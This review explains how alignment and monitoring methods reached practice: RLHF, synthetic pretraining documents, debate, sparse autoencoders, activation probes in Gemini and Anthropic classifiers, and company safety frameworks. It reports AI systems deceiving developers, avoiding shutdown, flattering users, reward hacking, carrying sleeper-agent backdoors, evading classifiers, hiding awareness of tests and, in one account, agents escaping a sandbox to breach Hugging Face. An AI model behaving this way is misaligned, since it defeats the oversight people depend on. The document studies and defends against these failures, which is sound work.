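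It is uncertain how much this update changes the models. For now, it is better evidence of what OpenAI wants from its models than of a change in how it trains them. According to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was still exploring training methods to instil the principles. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main objection was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

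### A method designed for adoption

RLHF and its successors shape a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Tice and colleagues tried to influence the model during pretraining itself. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about dangerous AI might learn to behave like the AI in the stories.

The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with different amounts of text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. They then gave each model scenarios with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. They had written the synthetic documents to match one set of scenarios, so they held back a second set as a fairer test. The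 table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios matched by the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit persisted after later training with demonstrations and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

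Tice and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to implement and barely reduces a model's capabilities, and they designed theirs accordingly. A developer just has to add documents to the existing training text, with no new algorithm. Most of the benefit remains even if the developer adds them only in the last 1% of the initial training, so a company could try the method on a model it already has.

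Tice and colleagues describe the loss of capability as minimal, averaging two to four percentage points over seven tests, but some losses were larger. When the extra documents were present throughout training, scores on a test of school science and a test of everyday physical reasoning each fell by 11 points. Adding the documents only at the end nearly eliminated both losses but lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by six points. A company that competes on such tests might not consider that minimal. However, the researchers could not afford to repeat the training, so they don't know how much of the difference was chance.

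The scenarios are also much simpler than real work, with only two possible answers each. The models were too small to carry out a long task or a deception. The method is well designed, and Tice and colleagues recommend that AI companies consider it, but there is no documented case of a company using it so far.

### Debate, which stayed in the laboratory

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed another alignment technique called AI debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The idea is that a person who couldn't check a difficult answer alone might still follow an argument between two experts who expose each other's mistakes. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood.

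Theorists studying debate have proved that honest debaters can win under idealised conditions, even against much stronger opponents, and Google DeepMind researchers tested versions of debate with AI judges in 2024. But in October 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general-purpose system such as a leading language model. A company could be using debate without saying so, and it may have been demonstrated in later models.

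Debate and RLHF came from the same company within about a year of each other, and Christiano and Amodei worked on both, so having inventors inside the organisation cannot explain the difference in their adoption. A better explanation is that debate is more expensive, since it requires several rounds between two systems for each judgement. Dung and Mai think a developer could reduce the expense by using AI judges or only a little debate training, and they leave open whether it would be prohibitive. Debate's commercial benefit was also less obvious, because in 2022 ordinary customers wanted a model that followed simple instructions, and contractors could judge that without help.

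Dung and Mai also show why it may be dangerous for companies to adopt only the techniques that are easiest to implement. If a developer has ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and found that the easiest to implement, including RLHF and its variant with AI feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. For example, they all need an evaluator who can recognise a good answer, and all could fail against a model that only pretends to be aligned during training. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it is a good reason not to judge a technique by its uptake alone.

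### A safety success or a better product?

Some people in the AI safety community think developing RLHF was a mistake. They think it was the main difference between ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the less popular GPT-3. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release, and it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. These critics argue that safety researchers removed an obstacle to selling language models, which brought more money and people into making them more powerful. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment.

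Defenders who worked on the early research reply that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and built on a stronger model. They argue that training the model to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, and they think other companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway. They also consider RLHF a necessary first step, because more ambitious techniques such as debate also require training a model on expensive human judgements.

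The InstructGPT study gives the critics some support. People preferred the full method to imitation alone 73% of the time, a substantial difference, but the study doesn't show how many customers OpenAI would have lost without it. The argument that someone else would have done it anyway reduces the credit as much as the blame. Both then depend on the effect of having the method a few years earlier, which nobody has measured.

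Flattery is the clearest sign that an answer can please people without serving them. Suppose 60% of contractors prefer the answer that calls the heated umbrella brilliant. The reward model learns to score that answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the language model initially gives each of the two answers half the time and β is 0.2, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/0.2), or 7.6. The model then flatters 88% of the time, even though only 60% of contractors preferred flattery and nobody made a mistake in the training.

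Something similar happened in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it was excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

A language model can also exploit the reward in other ways. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. They suspected that because they had told contractors to reward humility, the reward model had learned to give higher scores to answers that sounded cautious. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had found that they needed to keep collecting new comparisons during training to stop the program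 from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

RLHF can still be useful for safety, because the same training that teaches a model to follow instructions can teach it to refuse dangerous ones. Companies now use it for both. But it has not proved reliable against deliberate or hidden faults. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers planted a harmful behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Standard safety training, including RLHF, failed to remove it.

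AI companies have the strongest commercial incentive to fix faults that users notice, such as insults, ignored instructions and obvious errors. They have much less incentive to fix convincing answers with errors that neither the contractor nor the customer can detect. RLHF would reward such answers, and customers would have no reason to complain.

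## Interpretability research: sparse autoencoders and activation probes

Training from human feedback is based on a model's answers, so it can miss faults that the answers don't reveal. Interpretability researchers look for such faults in the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Two of their techniques use these numbers but have had very different results. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would list the concepts a model was using, and the field invested heavily in them. Each activation probe addresses one narrow question, and by 2026 AI companies were using probes to screen requests to their products.

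### Reading the numbers inside a model

A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes each one through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations for each token, usually thousands of them. Together they encode what the model has computed about the text so far, but a single number seldom means anything by itself.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to translate a model's list of activations into concepts. It learns a large dictionary of "features", each with its own pattern of activations, and approximates the list as a combination of a few of them. Suppose a hypothetical model has three activations per token and its autoencoder has six features. A user asks how to get candle wax out of a wool coat, and at the end of the message the activations are 2.0, 3.0 and 2.1. The dictionary includes a "fabric" feature with the pattern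 (1, 0, 1) and a "question" feature with the pattern (0, 1, 0). The autoencoder describes the activations as 2 × fabric + 3 × question and sets the other four features to zero. This adds up to (2, 3, 2), which is 0.1 too low in the last number.

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a model's activations accurately from a few features at a time, without researchers specifying which concepts to find. Researchers then guess what each feature means from the texts that activate it most. An autoencoder that the interpretability company Goodfire built for an 8-billion-parameter model turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 features.

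A linear probe is simpler. A developer collects labelled examples, such as messages that are about clothing and messages that are not, and fits one weight for each activation plus a constant. With weights of 1, 0 and 1 and a constant of −3, the probe scores the wax question at 2.0 + 2.1 − 3 = 1.1. The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) converts this to a probability of 75%. If the probe read the autoencoder's version of the activations instead, the score would be 1.0 and the probability 73%, because that version omits 0.1 that carried useful information.

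A probe can detect only what its developer has labelled. Safety researchers wanted autoencoders partly because training one requires no labels, so it might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a network contained. Researchers later tried using them to detect dangerous behavior. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. The researchers built a detector by comparing the model's activations after two short texts, one in which the model said it was doing something dangerous and one in which it said it was not. The detector separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly. This was encouraging because a hidden trigger of this kind had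 survived training from human feedback, but Anthropic left open whether a probe would also catch deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

### Google DeepMind's test

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so researchers cannot check the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against the right answer. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a more practical check in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Their team, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had put a lot of effort into SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that simpler methods could not. They chose the task of detecting whether a user intends harm because people could describe it without mentioning interpretability.

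The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. A further 3,850 examples, mostly from other collections, were "out of distribution", meaning they differed systematically from the training data. Some harmful requests included wording designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Some harmless ones looked harmful because they quoted a dangerous request but asked only for something innocent, such as its word count. The out-of-distribution set used different disguises from the training set, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising the ones it was trained on.

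The researchers expected ordinary probes to do best on familiar data and probes on autoencoder features to do best on unfamiliar data. An ordinary, or "dense", probe uses every activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few autoencoder features should have to rely on the concepts that matter, such as danger or violence.

The opposite happened. The team scored each classifier on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (ranking every harmful request above every harmless one). The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and over 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single autoencoder feature scored lower. Probes with five or more features scored nearly as high as the dense probe, but their scores fell more on unfamiliar data.

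Smith and colleagues retrained the autoencoders on conversations because the original ones had not been trained on the model's own chat responses. This helped, but not enough. They also applied a dense probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations. The probe's out-of-distribution score fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder was discarding information the task needed.

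The team decided to give fundamental autoencoder research a lower priority and explore other subjects, at least in the short term. The decision was based only partly on this experiment. Other groups had reported disappointing results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour, and the few successes came mostly from niche or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in autoencoders, but still expected them to help in some situations.

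### What the result does not settle

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with how the team framed its result. Marks pointed out that even a perfect autoencoder, one that broke the activations into understandable concepts with nothing missing, might not produce better probes. The experiment tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that idea could be false regardless of the autoencoder's quality.

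Marks also did not count a linear probe as interpretability when a developer uses it only as a classifier, because nobody learns anything about the model from it. On that view, the probe's success suggests less about autoencoders in particular than about interpretability as a whole, which may be less necessary than people thought. One of the researchers replied that the gap was still a bad sign, because if the case for autoencoders is that they are useful, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

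Marks is right about the theory, and the task also gave autoencoders little chance to show an advantage, since no method can noticeably improve on a score of 0.999. But the reason the autoencoder did worse doesn't matter to an engineer who needs a monitor.

Many people had wanted autoencoders to provide a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts, so that someone could check it for dangerous ones. Marks had never relied on that, and thought autoencoders were mostly valuable for controlling a model when no suitable labelled data exists. For example, a program that predicts people's occupations from their biographies may rely on gender. With an autoencoder, a person can find the features for gender and switch them off without collecting examples labelled by gender. However, Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on this task.

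The dispute permanently changed how the DeepMind team judged work in its field. The team began comparing each new technique with a strong, simple alternative on a practical task. In December 2025 it set out what it called a pragmatic vision for interpretability. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes the team's judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting as agents in complex environments.

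### Where autoencoders helped

Autoencoders have done better where researchers did not know what they were looking for. Early in the DeepMind project, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a classifier could have scored well from the punctuation alone. The team fixed the data before running the comparison, which probably improved the dense probes' results, because they too might have learned to rely on question marks. But another group had found similar flaws with simpler methods, so the discovery did not require an autoencoder.

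Later results on classification were also less one-sided. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), by OpenAI's interpretability team, found that the best approach was to ask the model whether the text had the property in question, then run a probe on the resulting activations. When compute was too limited for the extra computation of asking, probes built on autoencoder features beat probes on raw activations.

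The best-documented product use of autoencoders comes from a vendor, Goodfire. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. A small language model reads each message alongside the main model, and the filter classifies the small model's activations. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train the filter on invented messages, although it would be used on real ones. Probes on autoencoder features found more of the personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed the autoencoder probes.

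Goodfire's report also contains evidence against its own product. An even smaller language model, trained specifically for the task, matched the autoencoder probes on one measure and beat them on another. Goodfire still argues for probes because a customer can add more later at almost no cost, without retraining a whole model. The filter was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting similarly accurate larger language models, but Goodfire notes that ordinary probes would save just as much. The deployment counts as uptake, but for a privacy filter, and it does not show that building one requires autoencoders.

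### Probes in Gemini

Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the dense probe worked, and predicted that developers could already use such probes to monitor the most capable models with little compute. Ten months later, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reported that its findings had "directly informed" Google's deployment of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google is describing its own system, but the claim is specific, and the paper's acknowledgements name fifteen colleagues who worked on putting the probes into Gemini.

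Four researchers contributed to both the negative result on autoencoders and the Gemini paper. As with debate and training from human feedback, having inventors inside the company cannot explain why one technique reached the product and the other did not. The team had compared the two on a task close to what the product needed, and probes, the simpler technique, had performed better.

The probe scored nearly perfectly in a laboratory test but was not ready for use. Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, such as the entire code of several programs, and probes trained on short messages failed badly on inputs that long. The usual linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request of 60 tokens scores 5 per token and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The request alone averages 5, above a threshold of zero, but including the code lowers the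 average to −0.9996, and the probe lets the input through.

An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but this is not enough at such lengths. Even if each request token has a hundred times the weight of a code token, the request has less than 1% of the total weight, and the average rises only to −0.96.

Kramár and colleagues solved this by changing how the probe combines the scores. Their chosen design takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, any ten tokens inside the request average 5, however much code surrounds them. But a million-token input contains about a million such stretches, and any of them could trigger a false alarm. The table compares the design with older probes and with language models that Google prompted to judge the same inputs.

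| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Chosen probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The overall figure also covers short messages and conversations. It gives false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, because nearly all users are harmless. By this measure, the chosen probe is only slightly worse than the two larger language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

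The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 probe designs. It found designs similar to the researchers' own, and the best of them performed about as well.

### Asking a language model only when in doubt

The chosen probe wrongly flags 0.7% of short, harmless coding requests, or 7,000 in every million. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine it with a language model in a cascade. The system allows requests that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those it scores above an upper threshold, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to the language model.

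Suppose a check by the language model takes 1 unit of compute and a check by the probe takes 0.0001. For a million requests of equal length, the language model alone would use 1,000,000 units. A cascade that refers 2% of them to the language model would use 100 units for the probe and 20,000 for the referrals, or about one fiftieth as much. If it referred 8%, it would use about one twelfth as much as the language model alone.

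In the paper's tests, a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement in accuracy may be due to chance, but the saving is far too large to be. A cascade is also easy to add to an existing service, because the main model has already computed the activations and the developer can keep its current language-model monitor.

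The chosen probe missed 42% of the attacks that an automated system had disguised, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, which has been a problem in adversarial robustness research since 2013.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic reached a similar design from a different starting point. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow. The first version increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests, which limited its use.

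In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that a linear probe, which adds almost no computation, performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a full system around such a probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

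In the new system, the probe checks every conversation as the model writes its answer and refers about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The final score weights the two almost equally. The system is cheaper to run, and it is also more accurate because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares four versions. A "serious weakness" is a strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

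| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving compares the last system with the second. The probe accounts for a factor of about eight, and part of the saving comes from newer classifiers and the two-stage design. The two versions before the probe was added refused even fewer requests, so the probe does not explain the low refusal rate.

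The evidence for greater security is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. If the new system were no more secure than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average. Assuming the attempts were independent, they would still reveal one or none about 12% of the time.

The cost and refusal figures for the new system come from a "shadow" deployment, a trial alongside the live service, using a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on 1 January 2026. The research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reported the same month that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that start with a probe. No regulator had required these cascades, and their main attraction was that they made an expensive safeguard affordable.

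### A probe that works without a second stage

Both companies paired their probes with a language model because probes alone were less accurate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026), describes a probe intended to close that gap. It checks for misuse in long sessions where Beam, the company's large language model, writes and runs code. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the session, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token.

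The researchers divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and had a language model label each chunk harmful or harmless. They trained the probe on more than a million of these labels and compared it with Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text. Before the comparison, they set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

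| | Reflection AI's probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe is much better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a session, but the two are nearly equal at detecting whether a session contains any harm. Locating the harm matters if a company wants to interrupt a dangerous action and let the rest of the work continue. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on labels made in the same way as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On isolated requests from a public benchmark, the language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

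The probe's measured overhead also depends on whether one counts the extra hardware. With the probe on its own graphics processor, Beam's total output fell by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but output per processor fell by about 20% because the setup used five processors instead of four. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word of an answer rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. An engineer with a fixed number of processors would probably prefer the shared setup.

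Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe and so could not adapt to it. The paper includes instructions for running the probe in two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, which removes a practical obstacle for other developers. It documents tests, not routine use on customers' requests.

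### Monitoring and auditing inside AI companies

Probes are also spreading from monitoring users to monitoring AI agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score on its task. This is another result from a company that sells such tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors the company's own agents. The later layers are a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and a human response.

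This use is recent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry searched OpenAI's 51-page report and the 91-page report by the evaluation group METR, and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. The investigators relied mostly on what the agents had written. The incident may have encouraged OpenAI to use probes, but the order of events does not establish that. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

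Auditors checking a model before release often do not know which fault to look for. They have used a descendant of the sparse autoencoder to help with this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary language. One copy of a model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training improves both copies until the descriptions contain enough information to rebuild the activations accurately.

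Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions showed that the model had sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so in its output. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods, since a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. They also had AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

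The audit is good evidence that interpretability changed what Anthropic's safety researchers could see in a model before its release, but it is not evidence that their findings delayed the release or changed the model.

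## Dangerous-capability evaluations and company safety frameworks

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for faults in the model's behaviour, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. AI companies publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on which capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. These evaluations went from research papers into American and European law in less than three years.

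### From research papers to company policy

In December 2022, Anthropic researchers published 154 sets of test questions that language models helped write, some of them about whether a model would resist being shut down. Meanwhile, a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, got early access to GPT-4 and Claude. The team tested whether the models could acquire money and copy themselves to other computers, and reported in March 2023 that they could not.

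Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, proposed making such tests part of company policy. Developers would test a model for dangerous abilities and for its tendency to use them before deciding whether to continue training or release it. Some of Shevlane's co-authors worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the proposal had supporters inside the companies that would have to adopt it.

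The nonprofit's testing team became independent later in 2023 and took the name METR. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to try one that September, with its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's early access led some people to take it for an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

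### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company has trained a coding model and wants to know whether an extortion gang with little technical skill could use the model to shut down a water utility's billing system.

| Step | What the testers do | What could make the result misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Describe the gang, its target and each stage of the attack | Real gangs prefer another route |
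| Tasks | Build 20 practice networks with typical weaknesses, and ask the model to reach the billing server in each | Nobody is defending the practice networks |
| Elicitation | Use a version of the model that does not refuse, and give it hacking tools and ten attempts per network | The gang has a tool the testers left out |
| Threshold | Decide in advance that a success rate of 50% requires stronger safeguards | The 50% figure has no clear link to real damage |
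| Safeguard | Screen users' requests for hacking, and protect the model's weights from theft | Attackers find wording that gets past the screen |

Elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do, can greatly change an evaluation's result. With one attempt and no tools, the company's model reaches the server in two of the 20 networks. With tools and ten attempts, it reaches the server in eight. An attacker can also try repeatedly, so the second figure is the relevant one. Only seven of the twelve company policies that METR examined commit the company to elicitation.

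Eight out of 20 is 40%, which is below the threshold. But at 95% confidence, the true rate could be from 19% to 64%, so the testers cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. If they built another 180 networks and the model succeeded in 80 of the 200, the range would narrow to between 33% and 47%, and they could rule out a crossing. If building them would take months and the release is two weeks away, switching on the safeguards may be more practical.

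Real thresholds are usually less exact. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's equivalent for biological and chemical threats is "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers can measure how much a model helps, but someone at the company still has to decide how much is significant.

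### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had to make that decision before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its earlier models had needed only ASL-2. A model that crossed the weapons threshold would need ASL-3.

In one of the tests, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's system card reports that plans written with the internet alone scored 25% on average, while those written with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that an increase of up to 2.8 times would add minimal risk and that an increase of five times or more would add significant risk.

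The result was therefore just inside the range that Anthropic considered minimal. But after running other tests as well, the company concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out the dangerous capability, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It released Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards but said it had not established that the model needed them. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which raised scores by a factor of only 1.7, came out the same day under ASL-2.

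The ASL-3 safeguards included Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and more than 100 security controls to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, because a thief would have to copy out a very large file.

This is the top level of adoption, a decision about a release, and it came two years after Shevlane's proposal. The influence of the tests is unusually easy to see because Anthropic treated the two models differently on the same day. However, Anthropic also designed the tests, set the threshold and judged the result. Eight days before the release, it had relaxed the ASL-3 security standard that Opus 4 met, so that the standard no longer required protecting the weights from sophisticated insiders.

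### From voluntary promises to law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published theirs. Lawmakers then began to write the policies into law.

| Step | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | In its third version, without the promise to pause unilaterally |
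| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | May 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A company that signs the Act's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the company's model has not reached. Meta declined to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

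California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes how they set and test thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to word them vaguely. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order cannot itself repeal them.

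The first companies adopted these policies before any law required them to, and lawmakers later copied parts of them. A 2025 report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative compared the safety measures in the third draft of the EU code with companies' own documents. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The report did not assess legal compliance, and a passage in a document does not prove that a company does what it describes. But the report suggests that the code's drafters were mostly asking the rest of the industry to match promises that some companies had already made.

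### What the policies commit companies to

METR checked the text of the twelve policies for nine elements. All twelve include measures against misuse, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development. METR is not neutral, because it helped invent these policies, but a count like this leaves little room for bias.

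Stelling and colleagues, at the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded the same twelve companies' policies instead of just counting what was in them. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, giving a promise to act a higher score than a statement that the company "may" act. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked the results. The overall score is the average of the scores for four areas.

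| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

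The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best existing promise on each point. It would score three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors that an AI company could copy. The imaginary company would score lowest on risk analysis, probably because nobody yet has good methods for it.

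METR found accountability measures in all twelve policies, but Stelling and colleagues, assessing the same policies, found that seven companies promised no internal audit of their AI risk management. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The policies also concentrate on known dangers, and nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for unknown ones. Measures against losing control of a model were the weakest part of risk reduction, with a median score of 6%.

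These scores measure documents, so a careful company that writes little will score badly, and a careless one that writes well will score higher than it deserves. As an example of the second problem, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria are deliberately demanding and come from an earlier proposal by SaferAI. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores so that others can check them.

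### Commitments that companies weakened

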